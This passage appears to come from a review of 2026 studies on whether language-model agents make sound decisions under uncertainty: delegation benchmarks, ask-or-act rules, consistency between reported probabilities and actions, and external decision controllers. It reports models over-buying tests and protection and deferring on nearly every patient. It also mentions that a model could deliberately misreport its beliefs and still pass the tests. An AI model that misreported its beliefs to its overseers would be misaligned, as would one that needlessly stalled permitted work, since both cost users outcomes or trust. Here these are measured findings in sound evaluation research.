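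In one scenario, an agent assigns three jobs to a partner whose skill is uncertain. The first and third jobs are of the same type. For the third, the agent can delegate, which costs 12 if the partner fails, or pay 3.5 for a backup that always works. Delegating has a lower expected cost if the partner's chance of success is above 1 − 3.5/12, or about 71%.

The agent starts by giving the partner a 70% chance of being good at this type of work. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 30%. A success on the first job raises the probability that the partner is good to 87.5%. A software change then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's skill at random, which lowers that probability to 72.5%. The partner's chance of succeeding on the third job is then 73.5%, so the agent should delegate. If the first job had failed instead, the chance would be 51%, and the agent should pay for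 the backup. The second job is of another type, so its result doesn't affect these estimates.

The table shows how often seven models chose the best action, how often they got all three decisions right, and how many needless tests they bought in 32 scenarios where testing a partner first cost more than it was worth.

| Model | Best action | All three right | Needless tests (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
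| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 |

The models bought 108 needless tests, 61 of which could not have reduced later losses. In another scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that lowered later losses by only 0.046.

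Some models reacted to evidence in the right direction but bought too much protection. In a scenario about contracts, the cheapest policy was to keep the partner's basic contract after a success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. Checking only whether they became more careful after a failure would not have revealed this error.

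Sonnet also missed useful information that it could have gained from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first step cost slightly more at the time but showed how reliable a partner was. Sonnet took the cheaper step in 14 of them. Yet it bought the audit in all seven scenarios where similar information came from an explicit audit. It seems to have recognised the value of information mainly when its source was described as a check.

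Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's hidden states in 24 scenarios, so the models did not have to infer them. On matching decisions, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Correct probabilities were therefore not enough for either model to choose well.

Each model attempted each scenario only once, so some of these changes may be random. The benchmark also doesn't test how well a model can judge a real colleague or another AI system when the prompt doesn't give their error rates. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score shows that a model can make these choices when it has all the numbers, but it is little evidence of how well the model would estimate them.

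### Acting when some questions are still open

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for requests that leave something out. The agent should act if at least one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have. If each possible preference has an acceptable action but no action suits them all, the agent should ask the user. If no action meets the user's requirements, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

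In one example, four people are choosing among four apartments. Each has ranked them, and the group normally wants the apartment whose worst ranking by any resident is as good as possible. The six versions below change one thing at a time:

| What is unknown or required | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Whether one resident prefers apartment 3 or 1 | Choose apartment 1 |
| Whether the same resident prefers apartment 1 or 2 | Ask the resident |
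| Whether to go by the total of the ranks or by the most first choices | Choose apartment 4 |
| Whether to use one of those rules or protect the least satisfied resident | Ask which rule to use |
| Rent up to 10,000 and a commute of up to 18 minutes | Choose apartment 3 |
| Rent up to 7,000 and a commute of up to 18 minutes | Propose relaxing one limit |

In the first version, apartment 1 is best whatever the resident answers, so the model doesn't need to ask. In the second, the best choice is apartment 1 or 2, depending on the answer. A model that asks whenever a preference is missing handles only the second version correctly.

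Li and colleagues generated 4,320 such tasks about apartments, meetings, and the allocation and matching of people and objects. The correct response was to act in half of them. GPT-6 Astra made 321 errors, of which 303 were on tasks where it already had enough information to act. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 468 out of 551. As a share of the tasks of each kind, the error rates were:

| Model | When it should have acted | When it should have asked or proposed a change |
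|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.7% | 3.8% |

The models tested by Barkan and colleagues made a different error, accepting too many contracts because they overestimated their ability to write working code. Astra and Sonnet 5 failed to notice that a missing detail made no difference. A general instruction to be more careful might reduce the first error and increase the second.

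The prompt's wording made a considerable difference. On half of the same tasks, the researchers specified exactly what each type of response had to contain. In another version, they also asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

| Model | Original prompt | Exact response format | Format and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
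| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 94.2% |

The evidence requirement resembles the first steps of a decision-theoretic method, because the model must write down the possibilities and compare the actions under each one. It helped all three models overall, but Sonnet became slightly worse at judging whether a request was feasible.

The rule ignores probabilities and stakes. An agent following it asks even when one preference is very unlikely or the options are almost equally good, although the answer might then be worth less than the user's time. The rule also works only if someone can answer. If the user is asleep and no action suits every possible preference, the agent has to weight the preferences by their probabilities, as it did when it didn't know whether the user could recreate the lost files.

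## Whether models act on the probabilities they report

A program that calculates expected utility uses the probabilities the model reports. If those probabilities leave out information the model extracted from the evidence, the program cannot use that information and may make a worse decision than the model would have made alone.

An agent that wrongly deletes a folder may have been overconfident, for example 99.5% sure that a backup existed when the evidence supported only 95%. Or it may have put the chance at 95% and deleted the folder anyway, though 95% was too low to justify it. Better forecasting fixes only the first mistake. Barkan and colleagues found that models were overconfident but made roughly rational choices given their beliefs, though the models gave the odds and the decision in a single reply.

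The two mistakes are hard to tell apart from choices alone. An agent that reports 95% and deletes the files may care less about them than the user does, so its choice alone doesn't show that it is inconsistent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides two tests for inconsistency that work whatever the agent's utilities are.

### Asking for the belief and the action separately

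The researchers describe a patient to a model and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. In a fresh session, they give the same description and ask whether the model can make a decision, and which diagnosis it would give if it had to choose. Together, these two answers amount to one of three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. The model cannot see the probability it gave earlier, so it cannot adjust the action to match. Experiments on people lack this safeguard because people remember what they have just said.

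The study tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout in four medical settings. The heart disease cases came from electrocardiogram records at Columbia University Medical Center, and the diabetes cases from a US telephone health survey. The cases of colic in crying infants and fever in children came from probability models built by an expert in paediatrics. The study gave each language model 200 patients per setting and presented each patient five times.

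### Does the action reveal something the belief left out?

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for 100 different patients. It may not treat them all alike, since its choices can be partly random. But if the 30% sums up everything it has to go on, the patients it diagnoses should be no more likely to be ill than the patients it clears. The numbers below are invented:

| Action | Patients | Ill, if the report is complete | Ill, if the report leaves something out |
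|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 20 | 6 (30%) | 12 (60%) |
| Defer | 50 | 15 (30%) | 15 (30%) |
| Rule out | 30 | 9 (30%) | 3 (10%) |

In both cases 30 of the 100 patients are ill, so the reports are perfectly calibrated. In the last column, however, the model's actions separate ill patients from healthy ones, even though it gave them all the same probability. This fails the sufficiency test, which requires that the action give no information about the truth beyond what the reported belief already gives.

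The model's utilities don't matter here because they are the same for all 100 patients. A model that gives more weight to missed diagnoses will diagnose more patients, and one that gives more weight to false alarms will diagnose fewer, but neither can tell which patients are ill without information missing from the reported probability. Yamin and colleagues prove this for a wide class of imperfect decision makers, including agents that sometimes choose at random, stay close to a default policy, or are averse to risk.

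The proof assumes that utilities depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If a model's utilities also make a missed diagnosis worse in a young patient, the model could fail the test while accurately reporting a mistaken belief. This hardly matters to someone building an agent, because any failure still means that the report and the action together predict illness better than the report alone. If the reported probability were correct given everything in the description, an action based on that description would add no information about whether the patient is ill, whatever the model's reasons for acting.

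All 16 combinations of model and setting failed. To measure by how much, the researchers trained a program to predict each patient's true condition from the report, then trained another that also had the action. The table gives the reduction in squared error from adding the action:

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
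| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | about 30% | 15.2% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, which is fair for the averages but not for heart disease, where the action removed between 10% and 22% of the error. The low figures for diabetes may also understate the discrepancies, because an action that hardly ever changes provides little information. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, which covers the same settings, found that models sometimes deferred on nearly every patient.

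Recalibration, the usual remedy for overconfidence, doesn't fix this fault. Changing every 30% to 40% still doesn't distinguish the 100 patients from one another, and all the combinations still failed after the researchers recalibrated the reports. Averaging several reports might help more. When asked about the same patient again, the models typically gave answers about 10 percentage points apart, so some of the information may be missing only because a single answer is noisy.

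A program can also treat the model's own choice as evidence. In the invented example, a program with good records would learn that when the model reports 30% and would diagnose, the actual probability is 60%. It could use 60% in its calculation even if it then overruled the diagnosis.

These results provide little evidence about the very high probabilities that an irreversible action requires. The researchers spread the 200 heart patients evenly across true probabilities from 0% to 100%, so only about ten were above 95%.

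### Do choices move with the belief?

A model that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the sufficiency test, because its actions carry no information. A second test, for monotonicity, therefore checks whether choices shift in a consistent direction as the reported belief rises.

Let p be the reported chance that the patient is ill, and let d(a) be how much better action a is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy:

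d(a) = U(ill, a) − U(healthy, a)

The expected utility of the action is then

EU(a) = U(healthy, a) + p × d(a)

Raising p by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 × d(a) to the expected utility of each action a, so the actions with the highest d gain the most. As p rises, the model should therefore choose actions with a higher d on average.

With only two actions, this means that the share of patients the model diagnoses must move in one direction. The figures are again invented:

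| Reported chance of illness | Diagnosed: passes | Diagnosed: fails | Diagnosed: reversed, but passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 70% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 95% | 5% |

This test doesn't require knowing the values of d. A program searches all possible values for ones that make the average rise at every step, and the model fails only if there are none, since no utilities could then explain its choices. However, as the last column shows, a model that diagnoses disease in the patients it rates as healthy also passes, because the program can find utilities that favour wrong diagnoses.

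For the real data, the researchers sorted the patients into five groups by reported probability and put d on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the smallest rise in d from one group to the next, using the values of d most favorable to the model. If choices change at every step, the score cannot exceed 0.25. Nine of the 16 combinations scored clearly above zero, and six had confidence intervals that reached down to zero. The remaining one, Llama on fever, clearly failed, with a score of −0.011.

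Such a flexible test is easy to pass by luck. By this report's own calculation, a model that used all three actions but ignored its reports would get a positive score one time in six, or in about three of the 16 combinations. In fact 13 had positive scores, so the choices did follow the reports to some extent. DeepSeek had the highest average, at 0.112. Llama came next at 0.074, ahead of both versions of GPT-5. Its choices broadly followed its reports, but it did worst on sufficiency because the reports left out a good deal.

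Yamin and colleagues also prove that no test based only on reports, actions and outcomes can be stricter than these two together when the utilities are unknown. A model that passes both behaves exactly as some nearly rational agent with the reported beliefs would.

### If there is no belief to report

One objection is that a language model may have no stable belief. It gives a probability or a diagnosis when asked, but the two answers may not come from the same underlying belief.

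In one variation, the prompt told the model that it would be scored by squared error, a rule that rewards honest reporting. This wording should not have changed any belief the model already held. The probabilities reported by GPT-5 with high reasoning shifted by about 7 percentage points, which is within its ordinary variation, but Llama's shifted by about 22.

The reported probabilities also broke the rules of probability. Suppose a model reports a 50% chance that a patient has heart disease if a certain measurement is abnormal and 10% if it is normal, and rates the two results equally likely. Before seeing the measurement, it should report 30%. In such checks, the models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical method, and no model was reliably the best. This inconsistency matters for systems such as DeLLMa, which combine many separate reports into one calculation.

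The tests check only whether a model's reported probabilities and its actions are related as they would be if both came from a single belief. They don't require that the model has such a belief, and passing them doesn't prove that it does. Yamin and colleagues compare a pass to a failure to disprove the report, and accept that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport and still pass.

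This reply is good enough for calculating expected utility, because the program needs a number that reflects the available information, whether or not that number expresses a belief. The objection still has some force against careless use of the results, because a model whose answers change with the wording has passed only for the wording used in the test.

### Inferring a model's losses from its diagnoses

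Four of the same researchers also tried to recover the models' utilities in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using the same models, settings and actions. They worked with losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed, and supposed that each model attaches one loss to a false alarm, one to a missed diagnosis and one to deferring. If the reported chance of illness is p, the expected losses are:

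- Diagnose: (1 − p) × loss from a false alarm
- Rule out: p × loss from a missed diagnosis
- Defer: loss from deferring

Suppose a model rules out the illness when p is below 10%, diagnoses it when p is above 60% and defers in between. At 10%, ruling out and deferring must have the same expected loss, so deferring is a tenth as bad as a missed diagnosis. At 60%, diagnosing and deferring must have the same expected loss, so deferring is 0.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The model therefore treats a missed diagnosis as four times as bad as a false alarm. Real choices are less consistent, so the researchers looked for the losses that made the observed choices most likely.

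The researchers also asked each model what losses it would use. For each set of losses, the table shows how often the model chose the best action given its reported probabilities.

| Model | Losses the model stated | Losses fitted to its choices | Fitted, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
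| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The losses that the models stated predicted their choices poorly. Those that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning matched its choices less often than guessing among the three actions would (about a third of the time). On diabetes, they never matched. The models tended to rate a missed diagnosis as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their choices implied. Asking about a specific patient instead of the condition in general made little difference overall.

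The comparison favours the fitted losses because the researchers chose them to match these same choices. A model that nearly always defers is also easy to fit. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached 98.6% on diabetes, which probably reflects constant deferral more than well-ordered priorities.

When models were told which losses to use, their implied losses usually moved towards the requested ones, though some stopped short and others went too far. In a minority of cases, they moved the wrong way. This happened in 12.5% of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek.

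The researchers then predicted how much each instruction would improve the decisions if the model adopted the requested losses exactly. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when the predictions used the losses the model seemed to have adopted. So the models behaved as if they were weighing one kind of error against another, though often with different weights from those in the prompt.

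When the prompt included the correct chance of illness, the models deferred less, as if they now assigned a greater loss to deferring. Predictions that held the losses fixed correlated slightly negatively with the actual improvement (−0.26), while predictions that allowed for the changed losses correlated positively (0.75). Adding a better forecast to a prompt may therefore change a model's willingness to act as well as its information.

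A model can use a probability consistently and still choose badly if the losses implied by its choices differ from the actual losses. This could explain why exact probabilities did not reliably correct the models' choices in Chu and Huang's partner scenarios.

### How closely choices follow expected utility

Helzner, in July 2026, proposed measuring consistency as a matter of degree. The method assumes that the chance of choosing an action grows with its expected utility:

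P(choose a) = exp(α × EU(a)) / Σ exp(α × EU(b)), summed over all available actions b

Here α is the agent's sensitivity to expected utility. If α is 0, the agent picks at random, and as α grows it comes closer to always picking the best action. Utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. A high α means only that the agent's choices follow from its beliefs and goals, whether or not those beliefs are accurate or those goals are good.

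Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. In one task the models chose which insurance claim to send for investigation, and in the other they chose between gambles on coloured balls drawn from urns, some with unknown proportions of each colour. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

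On the gambles, GPT-4o's sensitivity fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. If two gambles' expected utilities differed by 0.02, GPT-4o would pick the better one about 90% of the time at temperature 0 and 74% at temperature 1.5. Its sensitivity also fell with temperature on the insurance claims.

Claude showed no clear pattern in either task, but this is weak evidence that temperature had no effect. On the insurance claims, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 36 points of α or more per unit of temperature, so it could have missed a change as large as GPT-4o's, which was about 25 points on that task.

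The method also exposes a difficulty in inferring beliefs and utilities from choices. In simulations, Helzner could estimate α fairly well but could barely separate beliefs from utilities. Replacing half of the choices with gambles whose odds were known narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%, even though beliefs play no part in those gambles.

The revealed-preference study avoids this difficulty by treating the reported probabilities as the model's beliefs. It tested the effect of random errors in the reports and found that errors of about 10% changed the fitted ratios of losses by at most 2.5%. This test does not rule out systematic errors, such as reports that always leave out the same kind of evidence.

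### Stated odds and past results

An agent often has a record of past outcomes instead of a stated probability. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested whether this changes its choices. They gave 20 models three pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500, in versions with gains and with losses. Some prompts stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble instead. They call the difference in behaviour between the two formats the description–history gap.

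The benchmark was an agent that always chooses the option with the higher expected payoff. Among the leading commercial models, the choices of those trained to reason had correlations of 0.86 or more with the benchmark's choices, while the correlations for conversational models were below 0.5. The choices of 360 people had a correlation of only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend not to maximize expected payoff.

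With histories, all the leading models moved away from the benchmark, the conversational ones by far the most. One way to see this is through a fitted measure of decisiveness, where a value near 0 means choosing almost at random and 1,000 is the upper limit. These are the values for gains:

| Model | Type | Stated odds | Past payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Reasoning | 1,000 | 460 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 832 | 1,000 |
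| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 815 | 147 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Conversational | 221 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Conversational | 205 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Conversational | 181 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Conversational | 27 | 2.6 |

Ge and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact values. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern for losses. Even the smaller open models trained to reason had large gaps.

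A sensible agent may choose differently after seeing a history, because the worse gamble can easily have the better record in 20 results. But bad luck in the samples can't explain the whole gap, since the leading reasoning models were given the same kind of histories and mostly stayed close to the benchmark.

It can also be rational to prefer a certain $3,500 to a gamble that averages $4,000, because a person may have little use for the extra money. But the conversational models often changed their choice when the two gambles swapped places, which no utilities for money could justify. The reasoning models rarely changed theirs.

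Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference. Asking for mathematics in the prompt did not have the same effect. Most conversational models came closer to the benchmark when they had to give a one-sentence explanation, but they often lost part of that gain when asked for a mathematical one.

As a precaution, a program can count the successes and failures in an agent's logs and put the resulting rates in the prompt, so that the model does not have to estimate them from a long list.

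### Preferences that do not act as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) tested whether the preferences a model shows in one kind of task affect its behaviour in another. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94% of held-out choices.

Each model then entered a writing competition with essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each model was told that if its work won, a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models then compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which outcome had been promised for either.

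If the preferences acted as incentives, the better prize should have produced better work. Over 8,400 comparisons it did not, although other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| A prize the model ranks highly | A prize it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A direct appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
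| A harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). Larger differences in utility did not produce larger effects, and letting the models reason before writing the essays made no difference. The direct appeal improved the models' work, so they were not already performing at their limit.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, in which case even a strong preference for the prize gave them no reason to work harder. The effect of harmful prizes suggests that the models didn't ignore the promises altogether, but this effect could be a trained reaction to harmful content. The researchers left out the most advanced models because of their cost.

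This result is rather reassuring for agents that serve users, who don't want an assistant to work harder for outcomes it happens to prefer. But utilities fitted to a model's choices between pairs of outcomes may not predict what the model does when carrying out a task. DeLLMa uses the model's rankings only to predict what the farmer would prefer, so it does not need them to predict the model's own behavior.

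### How the findings fit together

When the task and the way of asking stay the same, the models' choices mostly vary with the probabilities they report, and a simple set of losses or utilities explains most of the choices. This pattern often breaks down when other conditions change, for example when the evidence takes a different form, when a probability is added to or removed from the prompt, or when the model has to work for an outcome instead of just choosing it.

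The evidence also supports asking a model for probabilities more than asking it for losses. GPT-5 with high reasoning reported probabilities that left out little information in three of the four medical settings, but the losses it stated matched only 58% of its choices. An agent's designer would do better to get the losses from the user.

The failures of the sufficiency test are compatible with Barkan and colleagues' finding that models mostly kept to a threshold on their stated probabilities. A model can keep to such a threshold most of the time and, in the remaining cases, act on information that those probabilities leave out.

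The sufficiency test conflicts more seriously with the revealed-preference study, which relies on the reports being complete. In the first invented table, the model diagnosed 20 patients to whom it had given only a 30% chance of illness. Someone using the study's method would take the 30% at face value and infer that the model treated a missed diagnosis as much worse than a false alarm. But the last column shows that 60% of those patients were ill, so the model had good grounds for diagnosing them, and the inference would mistake unreported knowledge for a preference. This risk is greatest for heart disease, where the reports left out the most information on average.

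## Moving the decision rule outside the model, and the limit on what this can gain

A language model can judge a situation well and still choose the wrong action. In the DecisionFlow tests, one model calculated the totals correctly but chose the strategy with the lower total. One remedy is to have the model read the text and supply estimates, such as a 95% chance that a backup exists. A controller, which is an ordinary program outside the model, then applies the decision rule to those estimates. The controller makes the same choice whenever it gets the same numbers.

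DeLLMa already does this in its last step, and systems from 2026 apply the idea more widely. The controller in *Agents' Last Doubt*, for example, predicts the chance of success, the cost and the risk of a critical error for each possible action. It combines these predictions using a utility function fixed in advance, picks the action with the highest utility, and has the language model carry it out.

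### The parts of an explicit decision

Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, breaks a decision into actions, context and a decision function. The context is everything that bears on the choice, including the model's estimates and fixed limits such as a budget. The decision function δ turns the context into an action, and the same context always leads to the same action. A common choice of function is

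δ(c) = the action a with the highest U(a, c), among the actions that context c allows

where the utility is a reward minus weighted costs:

U(a, c) = R(a, c) − Σ λₖ × Cₖ(a, c), summed over the kinds of cost

Each λ says how much one kind of cost matters, such as money or waiting time.

Model routing, in which a program decides which language model should answer a question, is a fixed-information decision of this kind. The router chooses based on the context it has, without trying out the models first. Suppose a small model has an 80% chance of answering correctly and costs 1 cent, while a large one has a 92% chance and costs 10 cents. If a correct answer is worth r dollars, the small model has an expected utility of 0.80r − 0.01 and the large one 0.92r − 0.10. The large model is better when 0.12r > 0.09, that is, when a correct answer is worth more than 75 cents. If the user needs an answer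 within two seconds and the large model takes five, the router can't use it, whatever r is.

Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* that routing among agents helps only when the agents differ in performance or cost. They also warn that such schemes can greatly overestimate performance and underestimate the cost of coordination.

### Booking a meeting

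Sun tested the separation on a simple task, booking a meeting from a written request. The system needs a date, a start time, a duration and the people attending. Some requests leave out one or more of these, or give them in an unusable form such as "Jack's usual slot". The system has up to six turns, and on each it can ask the user a question or make the booking.

In the prompted version, the model decides which to do. In the other version, the model only reports which of the four details the user has given, and a short program applies three rules:

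1. If the last booking attempt failed, ask a question.
2. Otherwise, if all four details are present, book the meeting.
3. Otherwise, ask for all the missing details at once.

Both versions used Granite 4 micro, a small IBM model, with ten runs of each request.

| Missing details | Runs of each version | Prompting | Separate controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
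| 2 | 20 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 20 | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 10 | 10% | 100% |

The prompted model often tried to book too early. With four details missing, it averaged 2.9 useless booking attempts per run, nearly half of its turns.

These results are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be for other models or tasks. All the requests concerned the same half-hour meeting with Jack, and the 10% figure is one success in ten attempts. The prompt was also very short and didn't tell the model to ask for everything at once or to ask a question after a failed booking, so part of the controller's advantage came from having better instructions.

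In another experiment, Sun did put the instructions in the prompt. The system had to identify one person among 200 from a partial description, and could ask for another detail, check a candidate, or reject one and try another. In a version with 13 candidates, the plain prompt succeeded in 85% of runs, the prompt with instructions in 95%, and the controller in 100%. In the hardest version, the controller reached 100% and both prompts only 35%. But in that version, checking a wrong candidate also ruled out others, and only the controller's count of candidates reflected this. The prompted model had outdated information, so the result doesn't show whether the model or the controller is better at applying a rule.

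The third experiment gives clearer evidence that a model can assess a situation correctly and act wrongly. Given a question and a few retrieved passages, the system chose whether to stop or retrieve more. For 50 of the questions, the answer appeared only after further retrieval. When the model was prompted to make the choice itself, it succeeded on 12% of these. When it instead estimated the chance that the passages were sufficient, and a program compared this estimate with a fixed threshold, success rose to 86%. (Sun's table has 14% and 88%.) In 64% of the failures where the model made the choice itself, it wrote that the answer was missing and then chose to stop. The success rate overstates how well the threshold method worked, though, because unnecessary retrieval didn't count against it. A program that always retrieved as much as possible would have succeeded on all 50 questions.

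### Finding the faulty part

A separate controller also makes mistakes easier to trace. When Sun repeated the calendar test with Llama 3 8B, the controller's success rate was 75% with one detail missing but 100% with two, even though the first task should be easier. The log showed that the model had correctly reported that only the duration was missing, and the controller had correctly decided to ask, but the part of the system that wrote the question asked about the date and time. Sun changed that part's prompt to allow questions only about missing details, and the success rate rose to 100%.

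One of the remaining failures had a different cause. The controller followed its rules correctly, but the model had given it a false report. When a request mentioned "the usual team", the model reported that it knew who was attending, so the controller wrote "the usual team" into the calendar.

In the file example, a log like this would show whether the agent deleted a folder because it overestimated the chance of a backup, because someone set the loss too low, or because the program contained an error. Each fault needs a different fix. With a single prompt, the only evidence is the model's own explanation, which may not describe how it reached the decision.

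### Should the controller be Bayesian?

Sun's controller can use any explicit rule. In their May 2026 position paper, Papamarkou and colleagues argue for a controller that keeps probabilities for the facts that matter, updates them on new evidence using Bayes' rule, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The language models don't need to change, because the controller treats their output as evidence.

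Part of the argument is that a model's built-in probabilities measure how likely each next word is, not how likely an answer is to be true. Probability can be spread across several wordings of the same answer, or concentrated on one wording while the fact in question is still in doubt. Papamarkou and colleagues also cite tests in which models' predictions broke rules that Bayesian updating must obey. Making a large model fully Bayesian would take an enormous amount of computation, whereas a controller may need to track only one or two facts.

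In their main example, several agents help write a piece of code, and the controller tracks the probability that it will pass all its tests. One agent writes the code, another finds similar examples, and a third looks for security problems. Each message z from agent i changes the belief r as follows:

new r(y) ∝ old r(y) × p(z | y)^α

Here y is "passes" or "fails", and α is a weight for the agent's reliability. The term p(z | y) is how often the agent sends such a message when y is true, and the controller learns it from past tasks. The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to one.

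The weight α matters when agents repeat one another. Suppose the code is as likely to pass as to fail, and a reviewer approves working code three times as often as faulty code. One approval makes the odds 3 to 1, or 75%. Approvals from three independent reviewers make them 27 to 1, or 96%. But if the three reviewers are copies of one model with the same prompt, the second and third approvals may add no information. Setting α to 1/3 for each reviewer keeps the odds at 3 to 1.

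One formula in the paper weights each agent by its past accuracy, so three copies of a model would get the same weights as three equally accurate independent reviewers. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping evidence can make the controller overconfident, and list better ways of combining it as an open problem.

They answer several rival views, including the view that good prompts are enough because current models can plan and reason. They concede that prompting works well for short tasks with low stakes, and that there is little evidence that agents need an explicit Bayesian layer. They expect such a layer to matter more as tasks get longer, mistakes become more serious and agents use more tools. This prediction is plausible, but the paper contains no experiments to test it.

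Papamarkou and colleagues argue that explicit beliefs are most useful when a system must judge whether more evidence is worth gathering, decline to act or call in a person. They are responding to the view that other methods handle uncertainty as well without explicit probabilities. Reinforcement learning finds good actions by trial and error, and worst-case methods choose the action whose worst result is least bad. The file example supports their argument against worst-case methods, which would archive every folder that might lack a backup, even with 99.9% confidence that one exists. Reinforcement learning could learn the right threshold, but only by losing some folders, real or simulated. If the loss then changed from −500 to −50, it would need retraining, while a controller would only need the new number.

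A third group of researchers wants to make language models Bayesian. The position paper's argument would hold even if they succeeded, because a perfectly Bayesian model would still need utilities and a rule for choosing an action.

*Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, June 2026) tested the code example with six language models on nine sets of programming problems. Correct code was worth 100 points, and the controller had to decide when to submit it to a final test. If the test deducted 90 points, submitting raised the expected score only when the code was more than 90% likely to be correct, so an accurate estimate of that probability was valuable. If it deducted 5, the threshold was 5%, and the exact estimate hardly mattered. The Bayesian controller was most useful when the final test deducted many points, the first draft was usually wrong, and checks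 with smaller deductions were informative but unreliable. When the final test deducted few points, or one of those checks predicted its result well, simple fixed rules were preferable.

### Solving the problem from the model's own estimates

If a model's estimates are good enough to act on, a program that uses them should choose better than the model does by itself. In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) tested this in a simulation of a coding agent. They call a language model that runs inside such a program a "Bellman language model", after the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose equation gives the best move in each situation.

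The simulated agent could be in any of 46 situations. Each move took some number of minutes and could lead to different results. A language model read a one-page description and estimated the probability of each result, and a program used the estimates to calculate the best move in every situation. In a separate test, the model chose the moves itself. Vatsa and Eiers knew the true probabilities, so they could calculate the expected time for each method exactly.

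| Method | Minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Program using the model's estimates | 29.94 |
| Program using the true probabilities | 29.94 |
| Model choosing quickly | 32.96 |
| Model choosing after reasoning | 32.21 |
| Program that also tracks a belief about hidden facts | 27.9 |
| Program that treats the likeliest hidden facts as certain | 238.8 |
| Program that knows the hidden facts | 18.82 |

The model's estimates were as useful as the true probabilities, but acting on its own choices took 8–10% longer. Those choices matched the program's in only 54–59% of situations. Treating the most likely possibility as certain performed very badly because the agent kept repeating moves that didn't work.

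The simulation has limits. Claude wrote the simulated world, including its probabilities, and also played the language model. The estimates and quick choices came from Claude Opus 5.5, but the reasoned choices came from the older Claude Opus 5, so a current model might do better than 32.21. The model also received a ready-made list of situations and moves, which real agents have to work out from text.

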